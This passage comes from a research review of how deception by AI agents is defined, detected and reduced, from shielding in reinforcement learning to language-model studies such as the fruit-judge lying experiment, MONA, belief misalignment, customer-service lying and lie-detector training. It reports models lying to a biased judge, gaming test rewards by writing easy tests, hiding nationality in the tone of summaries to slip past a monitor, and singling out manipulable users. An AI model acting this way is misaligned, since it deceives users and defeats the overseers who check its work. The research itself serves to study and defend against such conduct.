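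The computation needed for the check also grows quickly. The check covers two settings in the war game and six in the number-reporting game, but a game with 20 yes-or-no chance variables has 2²⁰, or about a million. Sahbane and colleagues suggest testing a random sample of settings, or a compressed representation of them. Sampling would give up the guarantee, since a policy that deceives in one game in a thousand has about a 90% chance of passing a check of 100 random games.

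Finally, nobody knows whether the loop reliably arrives at a good safe policy. Alshiekh and colleagues argued that a learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments will also converge with their shields, because the shield and the environment together behave like a new environment. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) note that this holds only if the shield's restrictions stay fixed. In the deception loop, they change whenever a better policy becomes the reference. Since each new reference has to perform better than the last, the search cannot return to an earlier one, but it could still stop at a poor policy or, as in the example above, at a bluff.

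### What shields could verify by 2026

Research on shielding has since made much progress on physical safety. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best methods can handle environments with billions of states, roughly the number that 30 yes-or-no variables produce. They also stress that a shield's guarantees depend on how accurate its model of the world is. If the model leaves out something relevant to safety, the shield cannot protect against it.

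A typical current shield limits the probability of reaching a state the designer has labelled unsafe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents software that calculates how likely each action is to lead to such a state even if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The software blocks actions whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold. In one test an agent crosses slippery ground next to lava, and in another it avoids a patrolling opponent. The software can automatically generate the formal model for grid worlds like these, but someone has to write the model for other environments, and the calculation works only for small state spaces.

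Other recent work reduces what the designer must know in advance. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the designer knows which states can follow which, but not how likely each transition is. Their shield estimates a range for each probability and updates it as the agent explores. Suppose an action has a 10% to 30% chance of leading to disaster and the designer will accept up to 20%. A cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. But too much caution can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would narrow the range.

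Francesco Belardinelli, a co-author of "Honesty Is the Best Policy", worked on the same problem in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026). He and his colleagues learn the ranges from samples before training starts, and prove that the resulting shield keeps the risk below the chosen limit with high confidence. In their tests, the shield stayed within the limit, while shields that relied on single best estimates often exceeded it when samples were scarce. The method still needs a finite summary of everything relevant to safety, and the experiments used a simulator to collect the samples.

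In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) shield an agent without using a model of how the environment changes. The agent drives through a simulated city and learns from experience how likely it is to reach the next junction safely. On the larger of two maps, learning this during training reduced safety violations by 87% compared with a similar agent without a shield, and learning it beforehand nearly eliminated them. The designers still wrote the safety rules by hand and assumed that the rules were correct and the car's sensors were free of error.

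None of these papers deals with deception, and their methods do not easily transfer to it. A designer could label "a weak signaller defends and the target does not attack" as an unsafe state, and an ordinary shield would then stop weak signallers from defending. But the designer would first have to work out by hand that this outcome is deceptive. A general rule against deception could not just list forbidden states, because Ward's tests for belief and intention depend on what the agents would have done in other circumstances, which a record of one game does not contain.

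Experiments could provide some of the missing information. To find out how a target would act if it knew a fact, a designer can tell it the fact in some rounds and compare its decisions with those in the other rounds. This is practical when the target makes the same bet thousands of times, but much harder when the target is a person in a conversation, because each exchange changes what the person knows and the number of possible messages is almost unlimited.

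## Language models, 2023 to 2026

A language model deceives through the text it writes, and its target is whoever reads or rates that text. According to the abstract of "Honesty Is the Best Policy", the language models in the paper's experiments had the goal of being evaluated as truthful, and the paper's theory helped mitigate their deception. The abstract does not name the method or give any figures. Ward also supervised a companion study of models with the same goal, and the details of its experiments are public.

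### A judge that is wrong about fruit

Developers usually train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. If the raters make systematic mistakes, a model can get higher ratings by matching those mistakes than by being right. Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues (2023) built a small version of this problem in *Tall Tales at Different Scales*.

Their models read a short passage and answered a question about it. The researchers took an existing set of such questions and added some about fruit, written by GPT-4. They then trained two judges to classify answers as true or false. They trained the first on correct labels. For the second, they flipped the labels on the fruit questions, so that it accepted false answers about fruit and true answers about everything else.

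They fine-tuned models of several sizes on about 2,600 questions, using the biased judge. Some models were trained by reinforcement learning, with the judge's estimate that an answer was true as the reward. Others were trained to imitate answers that the judge had accepted. The share of fruit questions in the training data ranged from 0% to 100%. They then used the accurate judge to measure how truthful each model was on about 2,800 new questions.

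A false answer is a lie only if the model does not believe it. To test whether the model believed its answer, Hofstätter and colleagues adapted Ward's behavioural test for belief. They treated the passage as the model's observation, changed the passage, and checked whether the answer changed too.

| Answer when the passage describes apples as high in potassium | Answer when it describes them as low | Conclusion |
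|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The model is honest |
| Low | High | The model is lying |
| High | High | Its belief is unclear |
| Low | Low | Its belief is unclear |

A version of GPT-3.5 trained with the biased judge showed the lying pattern. It said apples were rich in potassium after reading that they have little, and low in potassium after reading that they have a lot. A model can only be wrong both times if it uses the correct information.

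The same model called bananas green whether the passage described them as yellow or green. Because such cases were unclear, the researchers gave it choices that would reveal what it believed. It chose an apple over a banana when asked what a girl who loves yellow should paint, as if bananas were not yellow, but it chose the banana when asked what would add a splash of yellow to a still life.

Hofstätter and colleagues found many reversed answers, even in a model with 1.3 billion parameters, but counted only false answers, some of which may not be lies. Larger models were better at limiting their false answers to questions about fruit, where the judge would reward them, and needed fewer fruit questions to learn this. When all the training questions were about fruit, the models gave false answers on other topics too. GPT-3.5 also learnt to stand by its false answers when asked if it was sure,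 without being trained to do so.

The models had not lost the ability to answer truthfully. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters gave true answers 14.83% of the time after training on fruit questions alone. Adding two correct example answers to the prompt, neither about fruit, raised this to 47.65%. The same examples raised GPT-3.5's truthfulness less, from 13.32% to 26.55%. The researchers did not propose adding examples as a remedy, and left methods for reducing lying to later work.

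### Whether the models intended to mislead

Ward's definition of deception also requires intention. Hofstätter and colleagues argue that training gave the models the goal of being evaluated as truthful, and that the models lied to achieve it. They call this argument informal and present the study mainly as evidence about lying.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, shows why deceptive-looking output is not enough to establish deception. A machine could flip one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it would trade and deny it, but it would never choose the denial for its effect on anyone. Shkolnikov therefore proposes testing for a deceptive mechanism by checking whether a model favours a falsehood more when misleading somebody would bring an advantage. For example, falsely denying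 a trade protects the profit, but falsely confessing to one gains nothing. In experiments with two families of language models, some deceptive-looking behaviour lacked such a mechanism, but in other cases what the recipient knew affected the model's preference for a falsehood.

Whether the fruit judge case involves intention seems to depend on whether the agent is the learning process or the finished model. If the judge had approved every answer during training, the models would have had no incentive to learn falsehoods about fruit, so the learning process appears to meet Ward's test for intention. A finished model may just have a habit of answering fruit questions wrongly. The study did not test whether it would answer differently if told that the verdict was already settled.

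### Why cutting the path is difficult here

The experiment by Hofstätter and colleagues suggests why path-specific objectives are hard to apply to language models, though they do not discuss the method. The model's answer affects its reward only through the judge's verdict. To stop the model from gaining by misleading the judge, a designer would hold the verdict fixed during training. Every answer would then earn the same reward and the model would learn nothing, like the signaller in the number-reporting game of Sahbane and colleagues.

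The same problem would arise whenever the reward depends only on someone's opinion of the answer. The designer could add a separate reward for true answers, but if the designer can already recognise them, an unreliable judge is of little use.

Shielding would leave the reward unchanged and reject any model that failed a deception check. In this experiment the passages contain the correct answers, so a designer could write pairs of passages with opposite facts and reject a model whose answers were wrong both times. But every possible prompt is a separate setting, so the designer could only check a sample. If the sample left out fruit, the check would miss the problem. A designer who already suspected that fruit was the problem could correct the judge instead.

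### MONA: rewarding foresight

If cutting a path removes the training signal, a designer can try to supply another. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, does this for tasks with several steps. Its method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward for unwanted behaviour through two or more steps that would not be enough on their own.

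Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with all the rewards that follow it. MONA credits an action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. The agent learns the policy

$$\pi(s_i) = \operatorname{argmax}_{\pi}\left(r^I(s_i, \pi(s_i)) + r^A(s_i, \pi(s_i))\right)$$

where $s_i$ is the situation at step $i$, $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The overseer must not base the approval on what the action actually led to. A plan that works for reasons the overseer does not understand therefore earns nothing extra.

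The paper includes a theorem about instrumental control incentives, the concept that also underlies path-specific objectives. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent has such an incentive to control the states and rewards of the current step and every later one. Under MONA, its incentives extend only to the current step, because it does not maximise later rewards and so gains nothing by influencing them.

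In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward between 0 and 1 for writing valid, correct tests, however easy they were, and another between 0 and 1 depending on how many of those tests its code passed. Across ten runs, ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but very easy tests. Models trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote code that did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. The starting point was somewhat artificial, because the prompt told the model it was a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

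Another experiment is closer to deception. A model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and the monitor rarely penalised it. With MONA, nationality did not affect the model's decisions.

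This result depended on where the approval came from. When the researchers let a fixed model complete the task and used its score as the approval, the hidden signals returned. The model being trained could again earn more by influencing a later decision.

MONA does not help when the agent can gain the reward in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, where a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. A flattering answer is rewarded immediately, as is a false answer to the fruit judge, so MONA would not prevent the false answer either. The agent still has an incentive to make the overseer think its action will turn out well.

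Sebastian Farquhar was the first author of both the MONA paper and the 2022 paper on path-specific objectives. The MONA paper cites the earlier one for its causal analysis of incentives, but compares MONA with other proposals, such as Paul Christiano's "approval-directed agents". A path-specific objective can exclude an agent's influence on a person within a single step, while MONA excludes the agent's influence on its own future rewards.

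### Training on what the listener believes

Other researchers let the agent influence its target and reward it for doing so honestly. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measure how far a conversation moves the listener's beliefs away from the truth. They call this *belief misalignment*:

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\lVert \phi - b^{n} \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b^{0} \rVert_1\right)$$

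Here $\phi$ is a list of true facts, such as the features of a house for sale. $b^0$ and $b^n$ are the listener's beliefs about those facts at the start and after the speaker's $n$ messages, and the bars denote the total distance between beliefs and facts. Another language model estimates the beliefs. The measure covers misleading statements that are literally true, but it ignores intention, so an honest mistake counts as much as a lie. Across 60 conversations, its correlation with people's ratings of deceptiveness was 0.79, compared with 0.74 for the best of four alternatives.

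The researchers then trained a model with 8 billion parameters to play a seller who wants a buyer to visit a house. The table compares this model with the standard instruction-tuned model of the same size, with belief misalignment rescaled to between 0 and 1.

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
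| Reinforcement learning to reduce misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Reinforcement learning produced a model with 77.6% less misalignment than the standard one. Abdulhai and colleagues describe the loss in task performance as insignificant, but the average reward was about a quarter lower. Fine-tuning on filtered conversations roughly halved misalignment with almost no loss in performance. In both cases, the researchers wrote the facts about the house themselves and could check every belief against them.

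### Rewarding the honest outcome

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests customer-service agents whose employer would prefer not to give customers what they are owed. Before each conversation, a neutral question checks whether the model knows what the customer is entitled to. This check serves a similar purpose to the third condition in Ward's definition, because it distinguishes lies from false statements made in ignorance.

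The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on its own conversations in which the customer had received the right outcome. The rate of deception fell from 51% to 40% (95% confidence interval for the drop: 3 to 18 percentage points). None of the other variants aimed at honesty clearly reduced deception. When the researchers selected conversations by whether a judge had found a lie, the rate fell only from 47% to 45%, which could be chance.

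The training that worked rewarded the agent for giving customers what they were owed, not for honesty, which left it less reason to lie to them. Selecting conversations by the judge's labels also raised the share of lies that succeeded, from 41% to 76%, in control conversations without any pressure to deceive. The same happened when the researchers selected for lying instead of honesty, so the cause was probably something about fine-tuning on these conversations.

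Results from an 8-billion-parameter model are also weak evidence of what developers can achieve. Among the eighteen models in the main test, GPT-5.5 never lied when it had only an incentive to lie, and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of the conversations.

### Lie detectors in training

A lie detector can help when checking every answer would be too expensive. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) introduced a method that uses a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to flag answers that look deceptive. Flagged answers go to an expensive, reliable reviewer, and the rest go to a cheap one that plausible lies can fool. The model then trains on the reviewers' preferences.

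Unlike a path-specific objective, lie detector oversight leaves the incentive to lie in place. The highest-scoring policy is still to tell any lie that the detector misses and the cheap reviewer prefers to the truth. In the simulations in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), reviewers choose an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time, but a flagged lie only 12% of the time. Whether training produces an honest model therefore depends on how many lies the detector catches.

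Hollinsworth and colleagues set the detector to catch 99% of the lies in the training data. After training, undetected lies made up 34% of the answers from a model with 1 billion parameters and 14% from one with 405 billion. The trend is encouraging, but even 14% is high. If the detector still caught 99% of lies, undetected lies could make up at most 1% of answers. It must therefore miss a far larger share of the trained models' lies than of the lies in the training data.

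The method also wrongly flags many more honest answers if the detector was trained on the wrong kind of data. When set to catch 90% of lies, a well-matched detector wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest answers from a Llama model and 1.9% from a Qwen model. Detectors trained on other datasets wrongly flagged between 3.7% and 14% for Llama and at least 43% for Qwen, as Hollinsworth and colleagues report in their summary of the work.

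They also tried a version that rejects every flagged answer without sending it to a reviewer. It worked about as well when false alarms were rare. This version somewhat resembles a shield, but it judges single answers rather than whole policies and uses a trained classifier instead of a formal definition of deception.

In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a monitor to search the full record of an agent's work for deception, and a fixed verifier checks what the monitor flags. In role-playing tasks, the method did 26% better than the strongest alternative at reducing deception.

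### What later papers took from Ward's work

Several later papers use only Ward's definition of deception. The customer-service study cites it as a formal account in terms of beliefs and intentions, and Starace and colleagues based their risk grades on it. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) cites the AAMAS paper but tests a different remedy, a reminder in the prompt that lying is morally wrong. In a simple guessing game, the reminder significantly reduced deception in eight of 18 models.

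*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of persuasion and deception by language models, credits "Honesty Is the Best Policy" with showing that reinforcement learning based on tests of truthfulness can reduce strategic deception. This sounds closer to rewarding honesty directly than to using a path-specific objective, but the description is only one sentence in a discussion of truthfulness.

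*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) also cites the 2022 paper on path-specific objectives. In that study, researchers trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. The models learnt to single out these users even when they made up only 2% of all users. According to the survey's summary, further safety training and filtering of the training data had limited success and could lead to subtler manipulation.
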